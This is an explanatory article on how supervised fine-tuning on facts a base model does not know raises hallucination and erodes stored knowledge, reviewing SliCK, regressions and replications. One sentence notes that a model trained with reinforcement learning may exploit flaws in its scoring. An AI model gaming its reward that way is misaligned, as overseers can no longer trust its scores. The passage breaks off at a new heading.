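# When More Supervised Fine-Tuning Data Makes a Language Model Worse: Hallucination, Forgetting and Calibration

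## What does fine-tuning add to a pretrained model, and how could more of it do harm?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a general text predictor to answer questions and follow instructions. It starts from a base model, a neural network that has been pretrained on a very large body of text. During pretraining, the network adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it.

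Pretraining stores many facts in a model's weights but doesn't teach it to answer questions reliably. Given the question "Who founded Science of Mind?", a base model might produce a name or continue with more questions, because ordinary text contains both kinds of continuation, as Yoav Goldberg noted in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). To teach the model to answer, developers continue training it on prompts paired with the responses they want, such as this question paired with "Ernest Holmes".

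The training objective stays the same as before. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the next-token loss is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)],

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives "Holmes" a probability of 0.9 after "Ernest", that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. One update step nudges the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole tuning set. If the Science of Mind question is one of 1,000 examples and the batch size is 32, the model meets it once every 31 steps or so.

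Full fine-tuning can change any weight to make "Ernest Holmes" more likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, for each chosen weight matrix W, so that the network computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Both methods use the same prompt, response and loss.

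Much of the evidence on what tuning does to facts comes from closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer questions such as "Where is Paris located?" ("France") from its weights, with no document to consult. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on facts from Wikidata, and sorted them by whether the base model could already answer them. The model always answered the Science of Mind question correctly. Below, a known example is one whose answer the base model can produce in repeated tests before tuning, and an unknown example is one whose answer it never produces.

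### Why developers expected more data to help

More training data usually makes a machine-learning system better, and early results on instruction tuning fit this pattern. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the instruction-tuned model FLAN, found that performance on tasks absent from the tuning set improved as the number of clusters of tuning tasks grew. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tuned models of five sizes on random subsets of 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks rose log-linearly, meaning by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled, and was best with the full set. On tasks that every tuning set included, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped, though larger models peaked later and lost less. These experiments increased the variety of tasks, so they give little evidence about the effect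 of adding more questions of a kind already present, and they don't concern facts.

The contrary idea is that pretraining supplies the knowledge and tuning mostly teaches the model how to use it. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the strong form of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that the later stages teach it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small tuning set should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 750 selected from community forums and similar sites and 250 written by hand.

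Crowd workers then compared the result, LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer it to the same base model tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues also tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on filtered examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold did not improve response quality. But adding only 30 dialogues to LIMA's tuning set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. The base model could probably already hold a conversation in some sense and needed to be shown when to do it.

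This evidence supports the claim about style better than the claim about knowledge. The graders scored helpfulness (in the 16-fold experiment, ChatGPT did this on a scale of 1 to 6), so the answers could have become more or less accurate while the scores stayed flat. The hypothesis is also loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", since critics have read them to mean that performance should saturate very easily, and have then shown tasks on which it does not. Still, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the idea that tuning elicits abilities and does not inject knowledge as a dominant perspective. Gekhman and colleagues accept the part about knowledge but argue that tuning teaches more than format, because the choice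 of examples changed how well their model used what it already knew.

### The conjecture that tuning teaches a model to make things up

The LIMA view implies that extra tuning data is at worst wasted effort. The suspicion that it could harm the model predates LIMA and began as an argument about imitation.

In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao published *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* on the AI Alignment Forum. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what human experts did, and SFT is a case of it. The trouble, Gao argued, starts when the expert knows something that the model does not. A knowledgeable person rarely stops to ask or look things up, so the model learns to ask just as rarely, with less information to go on. Write h for the fact that only the person has. The best the model can do as an imitator is to match

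P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h),

and sampling from this sum is the same as drawing a value of h from the model's own prior and then acting as if it had observed that value. In plain words, it guesses and then speaks with the confidence of someone who had checked. The mismatch also runs the other way: a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act as if it knew less. What suffers in both cases is calibration, the match between confidence and how often the model is right, which researchers often summarise in one number, the expected calibration error.

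Gao's argument covers imitation in general, including pretraining, and he thought the problem was already plain in GPT-2 and GPT-3. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, tied it to fine-tuning in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, later released as the Berkeley News podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured the base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. Suppose the tuning set includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns only to output what it has stored. Suppose another question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and "Solo" is missing from the graph. The answer in the tuning set is correct, but the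 model learns to answer questions whose answers it hasn't stored. The people who write tuning data can't see the graph, so they can't tell which case they are creating. Schulman therefore predicted that in Alpaca-style training, where a small model learns from the output of a stronger one, the small model would pick up the habit of answering and, with it, a greater tendency to hallucinate.

Goldberg wrote out the argument in the same month and limited it to requests that rely on the model's own knowledge ("What are common causes of flu?"). It does not cover creative writing or tasks where the answer is in a supplied text.

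The pressure comes from the loss function. In one unknown example from the data of Gekhman and colleagues, the question is "Where is Benedict located?" and the answer is "Hubbard County". Their base model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas on different tries. Suppose a hypothetical model puts half its probability on some admission of ignorance and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 places.

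1. The correct place has a probability of 0.0005, so the loss, treating the answer as a single token, is about 7.6.
2. Training raises the probability of "Hubbard County" and lowers that of every alternative. "I don't know" is one of the alternatives, and the loss treats it like any wrong place name. No term in the formula depends on whether the model had grounds for its answer.
3. The model can reduce the loss by storing the fact about Benedict. That helps with this one example.
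4. It can also reduce the loss by moving the probability of the admission over to the places. The correct one then has 0.001 and the loss drops to about 6.9, although the model has learned nothing about Benedict. The same shift pays off on every other example whose response is a flat answer.
5. Asked later about a town that appears in neither its pretraining nor its tuning data, the model names a place.

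Goldberg made the same distinction between memorising the single pair, which he thought harmless but not very useful, and generalising from it, which amounts to learning to make things up. He said the argument "provably holds", but that is too strong because the argument doesn't show how much of the training ends up as step 3 and how much as step 4. All three writers suggested reinforcement learning as a remedy, because a system that scores the model's own answers can penalise a bad guess, though Gao warned that a model may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

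In the comments under Goldberg's note, one reader objected by citing OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In that paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the supervised models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the chart pooled models of different sizes and that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest. A hallucination rate averaged over all sorts of requests could not show whether the conjecture is right, because the conjecture concerns only answers from memory.

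One commenter raised a more basic objection, that Schulman's picture fits a case in which training adjusts only the last layers and leaves the knowledge graph alone. If training can change every weight, the model can add "Solo" to the graph, much as it would have in pretraining, and learn the fact without picking up a bad habit. But SFT avoids the harm this way only if the model stores new facts as fast as it learns to sound sure. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model stores new facts much more slowly than it fits examples of facts it already knows.

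### Four things that "more data" can mean

According to this argument, the harm comes from unknown facts and the training needed to fit them, and has little to do with the size of the tuning set. But "more fine-tuning" can mean any of four changes, and the studies vary different ones.

| What grows | Example | What can stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct examples | 2,000 different pairs in place of 1,000 | Update steps, if the number of epochs halves |
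| Update steps | 20 epochs over the same pairs in place of 10 | The examples themselves |
| Share of unknown facts | 200 known pairs swapped for 200 unknown ones | Number of examples and of steps |
| Parameters changed | Full fine-tuning in place of LoRA | Examples, steps and share |

These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a tuning set has 800 known and 200 unknown examples, and training runs for 500 steps in batches of 20, which is 10 epochs. Adding 1,000 known examples while keeping the 500 steps doubles the set but cuts the unknown share from 20% to 10%, and the model trains on each unknown fact 5 times instead of 10. If the harm comes from fitting unknown facts, the larger dataset is safer. If the new examples had come from the same source as the old, the unknown share would have stayed at 20% and the number of unknown facts would have doubled to 400.

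The difference between the number of examples and the number of training steps also matters for interpreting LIMA. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or roughly 470 steps. A single pass over Alpaca's 52,000 examples at the same batch size would take 1,625 steps, so 52 times as many examples can mean only about three and a half times as many updates. As training went on, LIMA became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text, normally a sign of overfitting, but its responses improved. Zhou and colleagues chose a stopping point between the 5th and 10th epochs by hand, using 50 development prompts.

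### Two meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" also has more than one meaning. In everyday use it is a false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever its source. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, use a similar meaning. They break long responses, such as biographies, into single claims and check each claim against evidence. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use the word only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues had defined it in nearly the same way two years earlier. Both usages leave out errors in which a model contradicts a document it was given, for instance in a summary.

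If a tuned model names the wrong founder for Science of Mind, a question the base model answered correctly, the error is a hallucination under both the broad and the narrow definition. If it wrongly places Benedict in Texas, and the base model had wrongly said New Mexico, the error is a hallucination only under the broad definition. The definitions also differ on refusals. One of the scores that Becker and colleagues report treats a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refuses more often can look more truthful. Under the narrow definition, refusing a question that the base model could answer counts as losing a correct answer.

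The conjecture, as Schulman and Goldberg put it, concerns questions whose answers the model never had. A model could learn to make up answers to all of them and still keep every fact it started with. The narrow definition of hallucination counts losses among those facts. So making up answers to unfamiliar questions could not by itself explain the rise in narrow hallucination that Gekhman and colleagues measured in a controlled test of the conjecture. They allowed that the model might still store the correct answers but produce others, or that training might have erased them, and they did not try to determine which.

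## What happens when the examples contain facts the model does not know?

Gekhman and colleagues ran their test on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first checked, fact by fact, what the base model knew. Then they varied the proportion of unknown facts in the tuning data, keeping the number of examples fixed, and measured how many test questions the tuned model could still answer.

### Sorting facts by repeated sampling

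Every question in EntityQuestions comes from a Wikidata relation with its own template, such as "Where is [E] located?" or "Who is [E] married to?". Gekhman and colleagues picked 12 relations at random. They removed questions with more than one correct answer and any tuning example that shared a subject or an answer with the test set. The tuned model therefore had to answer test questions from what it learned in pretraining.

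Their sorting method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), has four steps.

1. Put four solved questions of the same relation in front of the question, so that the base model continues with a short answer. Do this with 10 different random sets of four, because the choice of solved questions affects the answer.
2. For each of the 10 prompts, record the greedy answer, which comes from taking the most probable token at every step.
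3. For each prompt, also draw 16 answers at random at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that favours likely tokens but lets less likely ones through.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the correct one and count only exact matches.

The method estimates P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M gives the answer a to question q at temperature T, where T = 0 means greedy decoding. It uses this probability to define four categories, and the last column of the table shows each category's share of the EntityQuestions data.

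| Category | Rule | Example (correct answer) | Base model's answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right with all 10 prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan with some prompts, Punta Gorda with others | 23% |
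| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sampled answer right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in any attempt | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

"Known" here covers all of the first three rows, even Scott McGrew's job, which the base model never got right with its most probable answer.

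The "Unknown" label is stricter, and Gekhman and colleagues checked it in two ways. Exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, so they read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were right at a different level of detail. They also tested the tuned models on the unknown questions in the test set. No model answered more than 3.2% of them correctly, so the original prompts can have missed few facts that the model already knew. An alternative method, which asks the model whether the correct answer is true and labels the question unknown if the probability is low, did worse on this check. When it labeled the same number of questions unknown, the tuned model answered more of them correctly.

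Invented facts would have been easier to use, since nobody has to check whether a model knows them. Gekhman and colleagues decided against them because a made-up person with a made-up birthplace resembles only a small part of the new information in fine-tuning data, where the subject is usually familiar. Pairing a real person with a false birthplace may instead contradict a fact the model has stored.

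### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Each tuning set had 6,142 examples. This is the sum, across the 12 relations, of the size of the smallest of the four categories in each relation, so any one category could fill the whole set. Gekhman and colleagues raised the share of unknown examples equally in every relation, which kept the mix of topics the same. They updated all the weights for 50 epochs in batches of 128, about 2,400 steps, and tested the model after each epoch.

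They compared two stopping points. Early stopping keeps the model from the epoch with the best score on a separate development set, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. Convergence is the end of the 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer.

The model learned the known examples faster than the unknown ones. In every mixture, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones by the early-stopping point. After that point, mainly the unknown facts were left to learn, and accuracy on the development set fell as the model learned them.

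Sets with more unknown examples gave worse test accuracy at every stopping point, and the accuracy gap between early stopping and convergence widened as the share of unknown examples rose. But every set was the same size, so sets with more unknown examples also had fewer known ones, and that alone may have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples and fine-tuned on the rest. A set with 25% unknown examples, for instance, shrinks to about 4,600 known ones.

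At early stopping, deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference, which makes sense if the model had hardly learned any of them. At convergence, models trained on the full set did worse than those trained on the trimmed set, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of unknown examples. Models trained on the trimmed sets also barely declined between early stopping and convergence. Long training on known facts is therefore close to harmless, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the damage.

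In the early-stopping comparison, one dataset was a third larger than the other, but its additional 1,500 or so examples gave no benefit.

The most extreme case is a tuning set made up only of unknown facts. The model answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at early stopping and 25.8% at convergence. A third of the test questions are about facts the base model doesn't know, so a perfect score is out of reach for any of these models. Accuracy fell on the questions the base model knew best, from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions and from 52.9% to 36.6% on MaybeKnown ones. Weighted by each category's share of the test set, these drops lowered overall accuracy by about 9.4 and 4.2 points, and small gains in the other categories brought the net loss to 11.7 points.

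These losses are hallucinations in the narrow sense. Gekhman and colleagues used overall test accuracy as a proxy for them. They reasoned that a model will get questions about unknown facts wrong however it is tuned, so any difference in accuracy between two tuned models must come from questions the base model could answer.

### The regression

Gekhman and colleagues then asked whether a simple formula could tie test accuracy to what the model had fitted. After each epoch, for every mixture, they counted the known and unknown tuning examples that the model now answered correctly, and fitted a straight line through all the results:

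accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known fitted / all) − 8.3 × (unknown fitted / all),

where "all" is the 6,142 examples in the set and accuracy is in percentage points. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86). Fitting known examples helps and fitting unknown ones hurts by a similar amount.

Take a set that is half known and half unknown. Suppose that, at some point early in training, the model has fitted all the known examples and one tenth of the unknown ones. The known share fitted is 0.5 and the unknown share fitted is 0.05, so

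accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42 ≈ 40.1.

By the end, the model has fitted all the unknown examples as well, and the second share rises to 0.5:

accuracy = 36.9 + 3.65 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4.

The formula gives a fall of 3.7 points. For the half-unknown set, Gekhman and colleagues observed a fall of 4.2 points, from 43.0 to 38.8. The formula therefore gets the size of the fall about right, but its predictions for both scores are 2 to 3 points too low. It is less accurate for a set made up only of unknown facts, all fitted, where it gives 36.9 − 8.3 = 28.6 and the model scored 25.8. The formula is a decent summary of the trend but shouldn't be used to forecast a particular run.

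The coefficients are also only correlational. Within one run, the epoch count and the number of unknown examples fitted rise together, so a regression on those data can't fully separate their effects. The deletion test is better evidence that the unknown examples cause the harm, because performance stayed nearly flat in its long runs without them.

### Spread to other kinds of question

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the damage was confined to the question types in the tuning set. They set aside 12 other relations, then dropped five for being too close to the tuned ones ("Where did [E] die?" might draw on the same knowledge as "Where was [E] born?"). The remaining seven included "Who founded [E]?", "Who owns [E]?" and "Who is the author of [E]?".

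The same pattern appeared at a smaller scale on relations outside the fine-tuning data. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the tuned relations. In the regression, the coefficient for unknown examples was −3.0 instead of −8.3, and the coefficient for known examples was 3.2 instead of 7.3. The regression fit even better, with an R² of 0.95.

Teaching a model the locations of a few thousand unfamiliar places can make it worse at saying who founded an organisation. Because the two kinds of question share no facts, Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture that fine-tuning teaches models a habit of answering without grounds. This is reasonable, but a general loss of stored facts would also affect unrelated questions, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Kaplan and colleagues later designed an experiment with made-up place names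 to distinguish them.

### The best examples are facts the model half knows

If unknown facts are bad for the model, is it safest to tune only on facts it knows perfectly? Gekhman and colleagues built a tuning set of 6,142 examples from each category, plus one with the natural mix, and tested models tuned on each of the five sets on every kind of question. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and then at convergence.

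| Tuning set | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

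The MaybeKnown set gave the best overall results. Compared with the HighlyKnown set, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown questions by almost 10 points and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. It was also the only set whose overall score did not fall by a statistically significant amount between early stopping and convergence. A likely reason for the gain is that the model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly under any prompt, so training on them does little to teach it to recall answers it gives only some of the time.

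The natural mix did as well as the MaybeKnown set at early stopping, so a developer who stops early may not need to select examples, as long as the data contains enough MaybeKnown facts. The mix fell behind with longer training, presumably because it also contains WeaklyKnown and Unknown examples.

The WeaklyKnown row shows that the harm depends on how well the model knows the facts. The model had some knowledge of these facts, since at least one sampled answer was right, but training on them to convergence still cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%. Filtering out only the strictly unknown examples would not prevent this drop.

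### The same result on open models

Gekhman and colleagues ran one experiment on one proprietary model, which is weak evidence for a general claim, and they listed this as their first limitation. Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment on three models with publicly downloadable weights: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

They sorted EntityQuestions with SliCK, using 20 prompts of three solved questions each, and kept only the two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They tuned the model on 8,000 facts from each and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts from the same relations. This is a cleaner measure than overall test accuracy because the base model had answered every test question correctly in all 20 runs.

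In the first one or two epochs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question-and-answer format. It got nearly all the known tuning questions right, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it started to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. The fall levelled off once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts it was going to learn, about 95% of them.

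In the control run, Kaplan and colleagues left out the 8,000 unknown facts and trained only on the known ones. Held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. Leaving out half the data also halves the number of steps per epoch, so the control isn't perfectly matched on training time. However, its accuracy stayed flat throughout, with no late decline that extra steps could have caused to appear earlier. This is the most direct evidence in this section that the new facts cause the loss, rather than fine-tuning itself.

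The two larger models behaved the same way but lost somewhat less accuracy. Their held-out accuracy ended at 85–86%, 11 to 12 points below the 95–97% of the known-only runs. Two model families besides PaLM 2 now show the effect.

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked facts that the models knew less reliably before tuning. In the small model, accuracy on these MaybeKnown facts fell 21 points, from about 64% to 43%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown facts, also measured from before tuning, fell 13 points. The larger models lost 18 or 19 points on MaybeKnown facts. These facts are thus the easiest to lose and, if the result from PaLM 2-S carries over, also the most valuable to train on.

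The result was reversed for WeaklyKnown facts. The small model could produce around 15–17% of them before tuning. Standard tuning on the mixture left this at about 14%, while the known-only control cut it to 4 or 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only on well-known facts may reinforce a way of retrieving answers that doesn't work for weakly known ones. There was a hint of the same pattern in PaLM 2-S, where training on unknown facts to convergence raised accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from 6.5% to 12.2% but sharply lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. So a known-only tuning set protects what the model knows well, but may make it worse at recalling what it knows only weakly.

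### Invented people, and questions that need reasoning

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) went back to using invented facts, which Gekhman and colleagues had avoided. This let them control exactly what the model had seen. They made up 3,000 people by pairing English first names with Chinese surnames (Darreus Hsiao, Hannalee Sui) and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject.

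They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, with many rewordings of each biography. The known tuning questions came from half of these biographies and the test questions from the other half. The remaining 1,000 people never appeared in pretraining, so their facts served as the unknown ones.

The baseline model trained for three epochs on questions about the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of known people. Dang and colleagues then made four variants, each replacing the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. With unknown birth years, accuracy on test questions about birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other attributes also fell by about half or more when its questions were replaced. In each variant, accuracy barely changed on the three attributes that still had known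 examples in the tuning set. On a separate test of real Wikidata questions, the variants scored between 14.3% and 17.9%, compared with 19.9% for the baseline.

They repeated the comparison on three more models. The figures give the share of the baseline's accuracy that each model lost, averaged over the four variants.

| Model | Attribute with unknown facts | Other three attributes | Real Wikidata questions |
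| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 74% | 3% | 10% |

Dang and colleagues trained the two larger models for one epoch at half the learning rate (the size of each update), so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even with this gentler training, the larger models lost more on the affected attribute, so these results don't suggest that the problem fades with scale. Kaplan and colleagues did find smaller losses at 7 and 8 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, but they used real facts and a tuning set in which the model already knew half the facts.

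Results for facts about invented people may not apply to facts about real ones, and the model did not know the invented facts very well, since the baseline answered only 44% to 65% of the test questions. Dang and colleagues therefore ran the same design on four real relations from EntityQuestions, with 500 examples of each. The pattern was the same, but the main loss was smaller. The affected relation lost 37% of its accuracy, while the others lost 3% and the general Wikidata test lost 7%.

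#### Where the unknown facts are concentrated

Gekhman and colleagues had spread the unknown examples evenly over all relations, so they could not tell whether the distribution matters. Dang and colleagues varied it by replacing between 5% and 100% of one attribute's questions with unknown ones, then either keeping or removing the known questions that remained.

Suppose a tuning set has 1,000 questions about birth years, and 5% of them are replaced with questions whose answers the model does not know. If the remaining known questions stay, the model trains on 950 known and 50 unknown birth years. If they are removed, it trains only on the 50 unknown ones. In both cases, unknown facts make up a little over 1% of the whole tuning set. When the known questions stayed, accuracy declined gradually, then fell sharply once unknown questions dominated. When they were removed, accuracy collapsed at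 low replacement rates.

Dang and colleagues conclude that a question type made up wholly of unfamiliar facts does more harm than the overall proportion of unfamiliar facts would suggest. If so, a tuning set with few unfamiliar facts overall can still teach the model to guess on one kind of question, such as questions about a company's new products. However, removing the known birth years also removed the model's only practice in answering birth-year questions correctly. Some of the collapse may come from that missing practice, and no run left out birth-year questions entirely to test this.

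#### Recall inside a chain of reasoning

All the results so far come from questions with one-line answers. Dang and colleagues also wrote 12 reasoning tasks, three for each attribute, in which the model has to recall a fact and then use it. For example, when asked which field Darreus Hsiao's degree belongs to, the model writes that his major is dentistry, that dentistry belongs to medicine, and that the answer is medicine. Other tasks ask for the difference between two people's birth years, or for the letters in odd positions in the name of a subject.

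One experiment trained a baseline on known people for all the tasks and the plain questions together, then swapped in unknown people for one reasoning task at a time. Accuracy on that task always fell, but by very different amounts. It fell from 67.7% to 9.1% on questions like "What year is the 10th anniversary of Darreus Hsiao's death?" and from 72.4% to 28.8% on the country of a person's university. On whether a birth year is odd, it fell only from 77.7% to 64.3%, but guessing would be right about half the time. This pattern would be expected if the model still follows the reasoning steps but starts by recalling the wrong fact.

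Performance on nearly all other reasoning tasks stayed within two or three points of the baseline. Dang and colleagues report that the plain questions lost more on average than these tasks, even when the questions concerned a different attribute. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings. Accuracy on the plain question about degree subjects, for example, was 29.7% in the baseline and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% across the 12 variants, with a sharp drop when the only unknown facts were birth years. With swings that large, a few unlucky runs could explain an average loss of a few percent.

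### Does stopping early always help?

In the work on PaLM 2-S, the harm came late, and early stopping mostly avoided it. With the invented biographies, most of the harm came in the first epoch. Qwen2.5-1.5B had lost 52% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch. The loss was 53% after 5 epochs and 49% after 20.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. After three epochs, the small Qwen model could answer more than 95% of the known training questions and about half of the unknown ones, whereas PaLM 2-S had fitted only a small fraction of its unknown examples when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training. The Qwen model was already well into the stage in which a model learns new facts. It had also learned the biographies recently and shallowly, and Kaplan and colleagues found that less secure facts degrade most. Even PaLM 2-S lost some accuracy when every example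 was unknown. At early stopping it kept 95.6% of the HighlyKnown answers but scored 52.9% on MaybeKnown questions, about 15 points lower than when it was trained on the natural mix.

Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that the harm from unknown facts depends on the number of updates. They put the question-and-answer pairs into a second round of continued pretraining, as running text, and reduced the batch size from 16 to 1, so the same examples produced 16 times as many updates. With a batch size of 16, replacing the known birth years with unknown ones lowered accuracy on birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. With a batch size of 1, the same replacement lowered it from 41.9% to 1.9%. Cutting the text into shorter pieces, which also increases the number of updates, had a similar effect, as did using ten times as much data. They conclude that the number of updates may be the only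 thing that matters here. It would be safer to call it the main factor, because a batch size of 1 also makes each update noisier, and the model trained only on known facts did worse with it too.

Early stopping therefore depends on a development set that can detect the damage and a tuning set whose tasks all reach peak performance at about the same time. Gekhman and colleagues note that when a tuning set mixes many different tasks, each may have its own best stopping point. They also tried filtering out the unknown examples or relabelling them "I don't know". A later section covers these remedies and the self-distillation method of Kaplan and colleagues.

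### What these experiments leave open

Three groups found, across several model families, that a model loses some of the facts it had when it learns unfamiliar facts through SFT. Their agreement makes the basic finding hard to doubt, but it is less certain how far the effect carries over to the way developers actually tune models.

The answers in these tests are mostly a name, a place or a year, and the longest are a few formulaic sentences of reasoning. In practice, a tuning response may run to several paragraphs and mix familiar claims with unfamiliar ones. SliCK can't classify such a response in its current form, because it compares one short answer with one correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues also left out tasks such as summarising and writing code, which could have introduced new facts that they couldn't count.

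The models are small or mid-sized. The largest parameter count given for any of them is 32 billion, and PaLM 2-S is the middle size of its family. The main runs updated all the weights, so they don't show what happens with LoRA.

Gekhman and colleagues varied the composition of the training set and the length of training but kept the set at 6,142 examples, which is the most important limit on what their results show about dataset size. Because the regression contains only shares of the set, it predicts the same accuracy, 41.1%, for 800 known and 200 unknown examples as for 80,000 known and 20,000 unknown ones, provided the model fits them all. Their data cannot show whether that is true. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million made-up place names, and their experiment suggests that the number of new facts can matter a great deal.

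## Does the harm appear with real instruction data, and does removing unknown claims undo it?

Sorting whole examples into known and unknown doesn't work for instruction data, because one response often contains both kinds of claim. For example, Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, includes the question "what is dark matter". The response explains that dark matter does not interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 4B, a small base model from Alibaba, can recall the first claim but not the second. When asked for the figure in several ways, it always answers 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Other responses contain jokes, opinions or deductions from what the user wrote, and need no stored facts.

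Becker and colleagues measured this mixture in the first exchange of each English Open Assistant conversation, about 3,470 examples. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to split the responses into 64,301 single claims, about 38% of which needed no stored knowledge. Of the rest, 21% were unknown to Qwen 3 4B, or a little over two per response. About two thirds of the responses contained at least one unknown claim, so deleting those responses would leave about a third of the dataset.

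### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Long answers also make the tuned model harder to grade. The usual method, FActScore, breaks each answer into single claims, retrieves passages about each one from Wikipedia or a web search, and has a language model judge the claim against them. In the version that Becker and colleagues used, the verdict is true, false or not known, and the share of supported claims is

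supported / (supported + unsupported),

which leaves out the claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. After ordinary SFT, for instance, Qwen 3 4B wrote a paragraph on the Brandenburg Gate with 7 true claims, 6 false ones (it gave the gate four columns and made it of white marble) and 2 undecided. Its share is 7/13, or 54%.

They used two sets of 500 prompts. In Biography, the model writes about the life of a person who has a Wikipedia page, and many of these people are obscure. In WildHalu, it writes about things such as drugs, software and buildings, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

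The judge accepts vague statements such as "she has released several albums" even when the model has made up the person it describes, so an answer padded with generalities can score better than it deserves. The judge did catch most of the errors when the tuned model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer (1 true claim, 21 false).

### Accurate training data can still do harm

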